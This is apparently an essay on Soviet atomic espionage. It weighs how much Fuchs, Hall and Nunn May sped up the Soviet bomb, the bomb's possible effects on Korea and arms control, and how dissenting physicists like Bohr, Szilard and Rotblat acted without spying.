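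Boris Davison's case shows how little a loyal person could do to clear himself. He was a British subject who had grown up in Russia, and MI5 worried that the Soviets might put pressure on him by threatening his parents, who still lived there. It read his mail for a year and found nothing. In January 1951 Attlee personally accepted the risk of keeping him at Harwell. Davison told Skardon that the Soviet police had once tried to recruit him as an informer and that he had refused, and he showed Arnold his family's letters. Fuchs, consulted in prison, called him probably the most trustworthy man at Harwell. Churchill's government eased him out in 1953, and the Daily Express reported that he had lost his access to secrets. When Davison left for Canada the next year, Arnold saw him off at the airport and wrote in the file, "May he now be left in peace". Ronnie Reed, an MI5 officer, had noted that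 the only way to be certain of anyone's loyalty was to watch him continuously, which was impracticable.

Peierls suffered for longer, mainly because of the Americans. Fuchs's arrest had interrupted atomic talks between the United States, Britain and Canada, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an essay from the British Foreign Office's historians, and the British government was anxious to show that it had become strict about security. MI5 believed Peierls to be loyal but noted that the FBI was not convinced that his friendship with Fuchs had been innocent. In 1957 Harwell told him that "for reasons of administrative convenience" he would no longer see classified papers. He resigned as a consultant and did not return until 1963.

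By the summer of 1953, according to the Express, Harwell had decided to recruit only British-born scientists with British parents. That rule would have excluded Fuchs, but it would also have excluded Peierls, who helped start the British bomb project, and it would have admitted Nunn May. Parliament learned in 1964 that the government had moved twelve people from their posts since the Fuchs case because they were foreign-born or had relatives in communist countries. Kassimeris and Price think it is impossible to know whether the stricter measures stopped any spies.

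## What historians conclude about the effect of the spying

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan, years before most American officials expected it. The bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union would have built one without the spies, but historians disagree about how much longer it would have taken. If the spies saved it two years, they can be credited or blamed mainly for what a Soviet bomb changed between 1949 and 1951.

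### Estimating a date that never came

Any estimate of the spying's effect has to start with a choice of which spies to leave out of the history. Leaving out only Fuchs and Hall changes less than leaving out every spy, including John Cairncross, a British official who gave the Soviets an early British report on how to make a bomb. Either way, the Americans would still have bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Soviet physicists would still have learned from this that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known for certain when they began.

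Hiroshima also changed Stalin's priorities. For most of the war, the spies were sending secrets to a government that was hardly trying to build a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian who met several of the leading Soviet bomb scientists, describes how little the Soviet government did with the early intelligence. Cairncross's report arrived in October 1941, when the German army was driving towards Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, but as late as May 1945 its leaders were asking for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

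How much time the stolen design saved depends on which task held up the test. A bomb needs both a design and fuel, so the test had to wait until both were ready. Suppose that Soviet reactors would have made enough plutonium by the summer of 1949 with or without spies. The stolen design then saved no time if Soviet physicists would have finished their own in 1948, but about a year and a half if they would have finished it in early 1951.

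Spies could do little about the uranium shortage and engineering setbacks that slowed the Soviet project. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find its uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it. Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town at the end of the war, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Kurchatov originally planned to have a bomb in 1947, but among other setbacks the engineers had to close their first plutonium reactor for a year.

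But the design could easily have become the slower task. Before the Soviets had any plutonium to measure, Fuchs warned them that a gun bomb would not work with it. Without that warning, they might have designed a plutonium gun and discovered the fault only after their reactors were running. Los Alamos took about a year to get from discovering the same fault to successfully testing implosion.

It is also hard to know what Soviet scientists would have found on their own. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

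Some historians prefer not to make such estimates. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) debated the book *Red Cloud at Dawn* with its author, the Princeton historian of science Michael Gordin, in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*. Gordin replied that he resists counterfactual reasoning and prefers to show how uncertain people were at the time. He conceded that this approach has a drawback, because saying that one event caused another implies a claim about what would have happened without it. Anyone who says that the spies mattered is therefore estimating what would have happened without them, even without giving a date.

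### How much time the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet project, Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that spying saved it roughly one and a half to three years. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) described his view more loosely, saying that spying saved "months or even years".

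The history of the Soviet uranium plants supports Holloway's date. The plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that if they had produced it sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simple gun type. So the Soviet Union could have built a bomb soon after 1951 without knowing about implosion. The argument isn't conclusive, because Fuchs and others also passed on information about separating uranium, and the plants might have taken longer without it.

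Gordin thinks the spies made less difference. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010), he said that the Soviets would probably have built a bomb "in not much longer" without spies. By his count they received about 1,000 pages of highly relevant material, but it was haphazard, often out of date, and in English. Beria feared disinformation, so he set up parallel laboratories to check and recheck every piece. He also kept a separate group of German scientists working on the problem in case the Soviet team failed. Only the heads of very large laboratories and their deputies could read the stolen papers, and they had to sign a promise not to spread them.

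Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, could not say where his ideas came from, so he gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Everyone else had to work out the stolen results again, which used up much of the time the spies had saved. The project did gain certainty, because Kurchatov had seen the answers and could stop his staff from wasting months on wrong ones.

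Gordin also says that Fuchs and Hall supplied only the basic idea of implosion, without formulas or scales, but this probably understates what they gave. Holloway describes Fuchs's account of the plutonium bomb as rather detailed, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York lists "important dimensions" among the stolen information. Khariton and Kurchatov also chose to copy the American bomb, which they could hardly have done from a basic idea. Khariton, who became the chief designer, told Holloway that they made this choice because they were under pressure to work quickly.

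According to The Nation, Albright and Kunstel's *Bombshell* estimates that the spying saved the Soviet Union two to five years. The lower figure agrees with Holloway's. The higher figure implies that without the spying, the first Soviet test would have come in 1954, three years after the uranium plants began delivering uranium. That could be right only if the plants themselves had depended heavily on stolen information.

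American forecasts from the 1940s offer a rough check, because the forecasters made no allowance for spying. Gordin collected many of them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that another country could have a bomb in 1951. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. General Groves leaned towards twenty years. The physicists came closest, but partly by luck. They thought physics was the main obstacle, whereas uranium and heavy industry held the Soviets up more, and nobody had allowed for Stalin's ability to drive an impoverished country towards a single goal. So although their date agrees with Holloway's, this is only weak support. Still, a saving of one to three years fits the evidence better than a few months or five years.

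### Why a second source mattered

Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, yet both told the Soviets that a plutonium bomb needed implosion. If Beria thought that any one report had a one in five chance of being false, and that two false reports would match only one time in ten, then the chance that two independent reports that agreed were both false would be below 1 percent.

This calculation works only if the reports are independent. If American intelligence had planted both, they would have matched. Two honest spies in the same laboratory would also repeat the laboratory's mistakes. The successful American test in July 1945 removed that last worry for the plutonium bomb.

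Confidence mattered a great deal to the Soviet scientists, who were afraid of failing. They told a story that Beria had listed who would be executed and who would be imprisoned if the first test failed, and that he used the same list to hand out honours after the test succeeded. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows what the scientists believed was at stake.

The overlap also means that each man made less difference than the two did together. If Hall had kept quiet, the Soviets would still have had the design from Fuchs. Albright and Kunstel argue, however, that Hall filled critical gaps in what Fuchs provided. Hall did not know that another physicist was already supplying the same secret, so he could not have judged how much his own decision would change.

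### What the Americans published

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves had censored it. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that it was supposed to contain only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one or two years.

That standard was generous, because a fact that takes two years to discover may save a rival two years, which is as much time as many historians think the spies saved the Soviet Union. Readers of the Smyth Report could learn roughly which plants a bomb project needs and the order of the main processes. Soviet officials translated the report and distributed it widely, whereas only a handful of people could see the stolen papers. Soviet readers also learned from what it left out. The physicist Leo Szilard complained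 that it showed other countries which road to take.

The British were uneasy about publishing the report, but James Conant, a senior scientific adviser to the project, argued strongly for it. In the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, the historian Barton Bernstein says that nobody knows exactly how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb, because much of the Soviet story is still secret. This makes the spies' effect harder to measure, since the time saved can't be cleanly divided between them and the report. The report left out implosion, which Fuchs and Hall supplied, but it explained the industrial background that made their information easier to use.

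### Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb, which gets most of its energy from joining light atoms. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that what he learned there was worse than worthless. They rely on a declassified history that Bethe wrote in 1952. The design at the time was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which an atomic bomb was supposed to ignite. Calculations in 1950 showed that igniting it would take enormous quantities of tritium, a rarer and very expensive form of hydrogen. Even then, the fuel would lose heat faster than it produced it, so a report from a second spy at the conference would only have corroborated a design that did not work.

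The design that worked, which Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam developed in 1951, compresses the fuel first. Other writers think Fuchs may have given away part of this idea. In *John von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein (2010) describes a patent application that von Neumann and Fuchs filed in May 1946 and that Fuchs passed to the Soviets in March 1948. Physics Today's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* identifies this patent as the source of the idea of using an atomic bomb's radiation to compress the fuel.

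If so, the Soviets do not seem to have recognised its importance at first. According to *The Soviet Response*, a short history of their programme, Fuchs's information guided the early research, but then Andrei Sakharov suggested a different design with alternating layers of hydrogen fuel and uranium, which the Soviets tested in August 1953. Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the Soviets learned about compression from the fallout of the first American hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, which would mean the Americans revealed the secret themselves.

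Fuchs had a clearer effect on the American programme. He confessed on 27 January 1950, and four days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Hirsch and Mathews are unsure whether the confession influenced that order, but they have no doubt that it influenced a second order, about six weeks later, for an all-out effort. Americans thus hurried to build a far more powerful weapon partly because they feared that Fuchs had given the Soviets a head start, although most of his information about it was wrong.

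### Whether the Soviet bomb prevented an American attack

The main defence of the spies' effect on history is that the Soviet bomb stopped the United States from using its own. The journalist Dave Lindorff makes this case for Hall in FAIR's *A monopoly on the bomb would be a catastrophe for the world* (2024), saying that Hall "proved to be right" because nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki. But the Soviet Union would probably have had its own bomb by 1952 anyway, so we can learn very little about the spies' effect from the decades since then. The defence depends on what the United States would have done in the few years after 1949 if the Soviet Union had not yet had a bomb.

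Lindorff answers this in ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer*. He says the Pentagon calculated that destroying the Soviet Union as an industrial society would take 400 bombs, and that the United States was mass-producing bombs to do it. Planners spoke of "A Day", expected in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to retaliate and the United States could no longer attack safely. Lindorff asks why else a country at peace would build so many bombs when it thought its rival was years from having one. His article in The Nation refers to serious plans for a preemptive "blitz" with the hundreds of weapons that would have been ready by 1951, but it doesn't name a plan.

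Lindorff's production figures are partly right. He told ScheerPost that the United States was making 100 bombs a year by 1948, but he told FAIR it was making 100 a month. The monthly figure can't be correct, because Barton Bernstein counts only about 170 American bombs in 1949. Bernstein counts about 435 in 1951 and 830 in 1952, so the United States did reach 400 at about the time Lindorff says.

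But military staffs plan for wars that their governments don't intend to fight. Gordin points out that Stalin also war-gamed every option, including an invasion of France, and doubts that Stalin was ever likely to try it. To show that the Soviet bomb prevented an attack, Lindorff would need evidence that Truman, or someone who could persuade him, intended to attack.

The evidence about Truman suggests otherwise. He was uneasy about the bomb. During the Berlin crisis of 1948 he would not endorse planning for its use and told his planners to stick to conventional weapons, which dismayed his secretary of defense. The United States did not attack during the four years when no other country could retaliate with a bomb of its own.

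A defender of Hall could reply that the United States had too few bombs in those years. By Lindorff's account, it had about six at the end of 1946, far fewer than planners thought they needed to destroy the Soviet Union. On this view, the dangerous years would have been the early 1950s, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union, without the spies, might still have had none. This is a fair point, so American restraint before 1949 does not settle whether the United States would have attacked later.

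The years after 1949 are more damaging to Lindorff's case. The Soviet Union had exploded its only bomb, and it did not test another until September 1951. If American leaders had been planning to strike before the Soviets could retaliate, the 1949 test would have given them a reason to hurry, and they had an enormous advantage. From 1950 they were also fighting a war in Korea. Gordin says Truman and later Eisenhower considered using the bomb there and decided against it. They didn't know exactly how many bombs the Soviets had, so even a small arsenal may have made them cautious. But Truman also had reasons unrelated to the Soviet bomb, including how it would look to use the weapon only against Asian populations.

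### Korea and international control

The Soviet bomb may also have helped to start the Korean War. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, saw no risk of American nuclear retaliation now that the Soviet Union had a bomb, and he asked Stalin whether he could reunify Korea by force. Stalin knew he had no bombs left but approved the invasion anyway. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that there is a lot of evidence that the test was a major motive for the attack, though nobody can be sure without the North Korean archives. Communists also won the civil war in China within weeks of the test, and the effects of the two events are hard to separate.

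If the test did matter, the spies bear some responsibility for the timing of the Korean War, which killed more than two million people by most estimates. The invasion came in June 1950, when, by Holloway's estimate, the Soviet Union would not yet have had a bomb without the spying. The war also intensified the arms race. The American military budget roughly tripled within a few years, as officials had proposed before the fighting began.

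Critics also claim that the exposure of Nunn May hurt the chances of putting atomic energy under international control. The case became public in early 1946, while Washington was still working out its proposals, and it made sharing atomic knowledge with the Soviet Union look foolish. It probably did harden American opinion, but the proposals were unlikely to succeed anyway. Bernstein explains that the plan required the Soviet Union to accept inspectors early and trust the United States to share its secrets later. Holloway thinks that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered, and Gordin is inclined to agree. Holloway also found that the two governments never discussed the substance of the issue with each other between Hiroshima and June 1946, so the scandal did not disrupt any promising talks.

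The spies may have damaged relations more at Potsdam in July 1945. Truman mentioned the new weapon to Stalin but avoided the word "atomic". Stalin knew from the spies what Truman was leaving out, and Gordin thinks this made him trust Truman less. An American refusal to share the secret would have caused resentment anyway, but without the spies Stalin could not have seen through the evasion so quickly.

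### Checking the spies' forecasts

Hall told Kurnakov in 1944 that the Soviet Union needed to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at the peace conference. Byrnes, the secretary of state, did hope to use the bomb for political pressure, as Hall feared, but the Americans seem to have gained little by it. Stalin did not expect a war soon and decided that the best response was to look tough. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Bernstein leaves open whether the American bomb led Stalin to ease some of his policies in eastern Europe in late 1945. If it did, the pressure Hall feared had a small effect.

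Hall's other predictions were less accurate. In the 1990s he said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb combined with a postwar depression, but no slump like that of the 1930s followed the war. The Nation, which admires him, admits that he was also wrong to expect a standoff between two atomic powers to lead to a ban on the weapons. Both countries built thousands of them. In 1944 Hall had called the Soviet Union the only country that could be trusted with the bomb, and Fuchs had complete confidence in its policy, but Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea less than a year after the first Soviet test.

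The most important prediction was that the United States would use its bombs again if no other country could retaliate with its own. This proved wrong from 1945 to 1949, when the United States had few bombs, but it was never tested with hundreds of American bombs and no Soviet ones. If Fuchs and Hall had kept quiet, that situation might have existed in 1951, during the Korean War, when generals were asking what the weapons were for. Truman's record suggests that he would not have used them. But Eisenhower succeeded him in January 1953, and by the longest estimates of how much time the spying saved the Soviet Union, it would still have had no bomb then.

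## What colleagues with the same worries did instead

Several people on the project shared Theodore Hall's fear of what would happen if the United States kept the bomb to itself. The Nation names three older physicists, Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat. Bohr and Szilard took their concerns to political leaders, Rotblat left the project, and none of them is known to have spied. But their beliefs were less like Hall's than the magazine implies, which limits what we can learn from the comparison about why he spied.

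### Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out the first modern model of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) reproduces parts of a memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944.

Bohr pointed out in the memorandum that the project, though immense, had turned out smaller than anyone expected, and that its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the materials. Other countries would therefore be able to build bombs too, and the American lead would be temporary. He argued that only an agreement could prevent an arms race, and that it would require countries to open their factories and military preparations to one another. No government would accept that without a guarantee of its own security. Bohr wanted the Americans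 and the British to raise the subject with the Soviet Union early, while all three were still allies. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that a later approach might look like coercion.

Bohr thought the allies could begin talks without giving away the design. At first they need only discuss what each would do if the physics that everyone knew in outline led to a weapon. They would share detailed information later, under a system of inspection. He also trusted the Soviet government less than Hall did. Robert Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood how little the Communists cared about telling the truth, and that he wanted to consult them early partly because an open world would not come naturally to them.

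Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944, a meeting that Farmelo, a historian of Churchill's nuclear policy, calls a disaster. Roosevelt talked with Bohr at length in August. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and initialled a short note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In it they rejected telling the world about the bomb, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

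A few days later Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who headed American war research, whether Bohr could be trusted. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded that he and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, both vouched for Bohr. But Bush had badly misunderstood the proposal. He believed Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and then let Britain and America keep the peace by controlling it. Bush might have been an ally if he had heard Bohr's argument properly, because he himself worried that too close a partnership with Britain would spoil relations with the Soviet Union, and he had just helped write a memorandum on postwar policy for the secretary of war.

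The same memo mentions that the Soviets had invited Bohr to visit and that he had declined. Hall, by contrast, spent his leave in New York looking for a Soviet official.

Bohr lost some trust by making his appeal, and The Nation says the FBI monitored him, but he kept his access to the project. The appeal changed nothing during the war. He argued for openness to American officials again in 1946 and 1948. He stayed out of the public debate while he thought the United Nations talks on atomic energy might still succeed, then published his letter in June 1950, the month the Korean War began.

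Some writers have suggested that Bohr did help the Soviets. A letter in The New York Review of Books cites Russian documents showing that he answered 22 questions brought to him by a Soviet physicist, Terletsky, in November 1945. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* argues that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, prepared the questioning to take advantage of scientists' idealism, and the letter says Kurchatov found the answers valuable. But the American government had published the Smyth Report three months earlier, so an answer could be useful without being secret. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) investigated a former Soviet spymaster's charges against Bohr, Szilard, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi and found them wholly unsubstantiated.

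### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. He had started working on a bomb in England in 1939 because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled General Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Bohr also talked to him about the coming arms race.

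Rotblat stayed for several more months. He said in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1989) that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and that this made him decide to leave. Hall handed over his first report that same month. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

The Nation says that Rotblat quit over the exclusion of the Soviet Union, but Rotblat said he quit because there was no German bomb, the threat that had led him to join. He wrote that he had no illusions about Stalin's regime, and he only stopped helping to build the bomb, without ever suggesting that the regime should have it.

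Rotblat's colleagues also knew about Germany's defeat, and he wondered why they stayed. Many told him they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all working at Los Alamos when Rotblat asked to leave. The laboratory's intelligence chief showed Chadwick a thick file that portrayed Rotblat as a spy. According to the file, he planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him to Santa Fe, where he had Chadwick's permission for his visits to a young woman in distress. They had invented conversations, and he could easily disprove the dates they gave. The intelligence chief admitted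 that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so that his departure would not influence his colleagues.

Rotblat did not publish this account until 1985, and historians have questioned it. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, says the circumstances were "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version, though "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, summarises Brown's argument that the project pushed Rotblat out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the Canadian side wanted to go back to Paris and see their old chief, a known communist. Chadwick could calm him by removing everyone who wasn't British from his own team, including Rotblat,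 who had refused British citizenship because he meant to return to Poland, where his wife was trapped.

The dispute over the French scientists, which gave Chadwick a reason to want Rotblat gone, surfaced in December 1944. Rotblat remembered hearing about Germany in October and asking to leave a few days later. If he was right, he made his request before the dispute surfaced. But the interviewer was surprised by the October date, because the best-known evidence about the German project came later. Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" for British physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool. Most likely Rotblat wanted to go and Chadwick had his own reasons to let him. Rotblat kept some connection with the bomb after he left, since Brown points out that he went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British programme.

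Rotblat's later move into medical physics harmed his career more than leaving Los Alamos had. Chadwick warned him that if he took a post at a London medical college, he would never become a fellow of the Royal Society. The society elected him when he was 86. His departure from Los Alamos had no visible effect on the bomb, but he later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

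### Szilard and the Franck Report

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, helped start the American bomb project and was chief physicist at its Chicago laboratory. In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush to hurry. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he argued that people would not make the sacrifices peace required unless they had seen the bomb used in the war. By the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he wanted to delay its use.

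In *Reminiscences*, Szilard complained that secrecy left him nobody to tell. He thought it pointless to talk to Groves or Bush, and he could not lawfully discuss the subject with any official between them and the president. So he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt and got a letter of introduction from Albert Einstein, who was not allowed to know what it was about. Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for 8 May. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, surprised him by hoping that the president would read the memorandum. Five minutes after Szilard got back to his office, he learned that Roosevelt was dead.

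Szilard knew nobody close to Truman, so he looked for a colleague from Kansas City, near Truman's home, and within three days had an appointment at the White House. Truman's secretary sent him to James Byrnes, the future secretary of state. Szilard warned Byrnes that using the bomb might soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, there was no uranium in Russia. Byrnes also said Congress would want results for its two billion dollars, and that a show of strength might make the Soviets more manageable in eastern Europe. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by this last idea.

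Groves called giving Byrnes a secret paper a grave breach of security. Compton tried to calm the uproar by setting up an official committee on the bomb's political consequences, under the physicist James Franck. So although the visit to Byrnes failed, it gave the Chicago scientists a proper way to put their case.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. It also predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

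The Franck Report also recommended that the United States delay revealing the bomb, so that its lead could grow, if international control was impossible. This is nearly the reverse of Hall's argument against an American monopoly. Szilard and Franck's committee shared Hall's fear of what the bomb would do to relations with the Soviet Union, but they thought a Soviet bomb was part of the danger. Their beliefs gave them no reason to help the Soviets build one, so we learn less about Hall from their refusal to spy than from Bohr's.

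Franck took the train to Washington in June to deliver the report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Szilard never learned whether Stimson saw it, and a military censor inked out parts of every copy. Four leading scientists, Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, considered the report's proposal and rejected it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

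### The petition

Szilard then tried a petition. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July and has seventy signatures, including his own. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated peace terms, and to weigh his moral responsibilities even then. An earlier draft had gone further. In a covering letter to colleagues at other sites, Szilard argued that people blamed Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have less excuse if they kept quiet (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

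Military authorities stopped the petition at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Edward Teller was supposed to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), Teller said he had decided to do nothing and that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls." In Chicago, Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it through Groves's deputy to Groves. Groves held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

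On the day Szilard wrote his covering letter, Groves was looking for grounds to act against him. He asked Lord Cherwell what Szilard had told him in Washington in 1943. In his reply, printed in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (1945), Cherwell recalled that Szilard had complained about excessive secrecy but refused to answer a question about work that began in Cherwell's laboratory at Oxford. Cherwell described Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness". This is strong evidence of Szilard's discretion, since Cherwell thought he had an obsession and was writing to a man who hoped for something damaging.

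Szilard was famous enough to escape serious punishment, but the junior signers had less protection. Officials later drew up lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Few continued in weapons work, because many could not get clearance and others no longer wanted to make bombs.

After the war Szilard wanted to write to Stalin about ending the deadlock between the United States and the Soviet Union. An American law of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments, so he sought permission. As he explained in *To Stalin*, he published the letter when he couldn't get permission, which meant everyone could read what he said to the Soviet leader.

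### Campaigning after the war

After Hiroshima, the argument became public. Scientists at the project's sites formed associations, which soon merged into what became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They believed, as Bohr did, that the secret would not last and that no country could be safe without international control. They first opposed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. They lobbied Congress and the newspapers and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946, and a civilian commission took over from the army.

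They had much less success on secrecy. The Nunn May case became public while Congress was debating McMahon's bill, and the final law imposed strict controls on information. The commission's first leaders tried several times to relax them. Wellerstein says they failed mainly because of the Soviet test, the argument over the hydrogen bomb and the exposure of Klaus Fuchs. The spies had made it harder for their colleagues to share atomic knowledge lawfully.

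The campaigners also got a serious American proposal for international control. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), a government study, proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous work and leave other research free. It accepted that the United States would have to disclose information that was still secret. The scientists won a civilian commission in the United States, but the United Nations talks ended without an agreement.

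Some of them suffered for speaking up. In November 1946 Groves advised the new commission's chairman to consider removing people he had cleared during the war despite doubts about their loyalty. Wellerstein thinks Groves probably had Szilard in mind, among others.

### What separated them from the spies

Concern for humanity alone did not distinguish these men from the spies, or even from Groves. Compton once asked Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. According to the CERN Courier, Groves said that mankind came first, but asked Compton to name an agency that could serve it better than the United States. Hall and Fuchs thought the Soviet Union could serve it better.

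The table compares the three dissenters with the three physicists who spied, at the time each of them first acted.

| Physicist | Age | Communist ties | Access to leaders | View of the Soviet state | Route to Soviet intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niels Bohr | 58 | None known | Met Churchill and Roosevelt | Secretive, but worth consulting early | Declined an invitation to visit |
| Leo Szilard | 47 | None known | Reached the White House and Byrnes | Feared it would get the bomb | None known |
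| Joseph Rotblat | 36 | None known | Close to Chadwick | No illusions about Stalin | None known |
| Theodore Hall | 19 | Once close to the Young Communist League | None known | The only country to trust with the bomb | Saville Sax helped him search |
| Klaus Fuchs | 29 | Party member | None known | Complete confidence | Fellow German exiles |
| Alan Nunn May | 33 | Secret communist | Known to Chadwick | Probably sympathetic | Soviet officers approached him |

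Party ties and trust in the Soviet Union best fit the difference between the scientists who spied and the colleagues who shared their worries but didn't. The two factors can't be separated here, because the men who trusted the Soviet state had learned to do so in or near the party. Communist ties also brought helpers and contacts, which may have mattered more than the effect of those ties on a man's beliefs.

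The other explanations fit less well. The Nation suggests that youthful impulsiveness led Hall to spy, but Roy Glauber was just as young, said much the same things and backed away. Nunn May was nearly as old as Rotblat, and Chadwick vouched for both men, but only Nunn May spied. Access to leaders might have given Bohr and Szilard a reason to be patient, but Rotblat took his objections no higher than Chadwick and still did not spy.

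Chance also played a part. If Hall's leave had ended before he found someone to take his report, he might have lost his nerve or found another way to act on his worry.

Six cases are too few to settle which of these things mattered. A trait unrelated to spying that exactly three of these men shared would pick out the three spies one time in twenty, because there are twenty ways to choose three people from six. Anyone who tried twenty such traits could expect to find one that fitted perfectly. Bohr, Szilard and Rotblat are also in the table because they became famous for their objections. A better comparison would be with the many communists and sympathisers on the project who worried, said little and kept the secret, but few of them recorded their reasons.

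### Whether closed channels lead to spying

One explanation for the spying is that conscientious people turn to secret action when officials won't listen. If so, we would expect people whom officials rebuffed to have been more likely to spy, and most of the spies to have tried raising their concerns first.

Bohr and Szilard were both firmly rebuffed, and both kept looking for lawful ways to make their case. None of the seventy people who signed the petition is among the known atomic spies. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even at Los Alamos only about one person in 500 is known to have spied. If being ignored had made the signers ten times as likely to spy, the chance of finding no spy among them would still be about one in four.

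The spies' own histories are more damaging to the idea. There is no record that Hall raised his concerns with anyone in authority before he went to the Soviets. He may have assumed that nobody would listen to a teenager, and he would probably have been right. But he can't have been reacting to the treatment of Bohr, which was secret, or to the handling of the petition, which did not exist until the following summer. Fuchs went to the Soviets within months of joining the British project, before he could have had much to complain about. If there is a moral duty to try lawful means first, it counts against both men.

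Nunn May's case best supports the idea. In his confession, as quoted by FAS, he said he had wanted to ensure that atomic energy "was not confined to U.S.A." After handing over the uranium, he decided to skip later meetings because "this clandestine procedure was no longer appropriate" now that governments were releasing information and international control seemed possible. If this is true, one spy stopped when an open route appeared. But he was explaining himself to the police, and he may actually have stayed away because of Philby's tip-off to Moscow.

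In 1946, while other scientists campaigned publicly and the United Nations discussed control of atomic energy, Fuchs asked German communists in London to put him back in touch with the Soviets.

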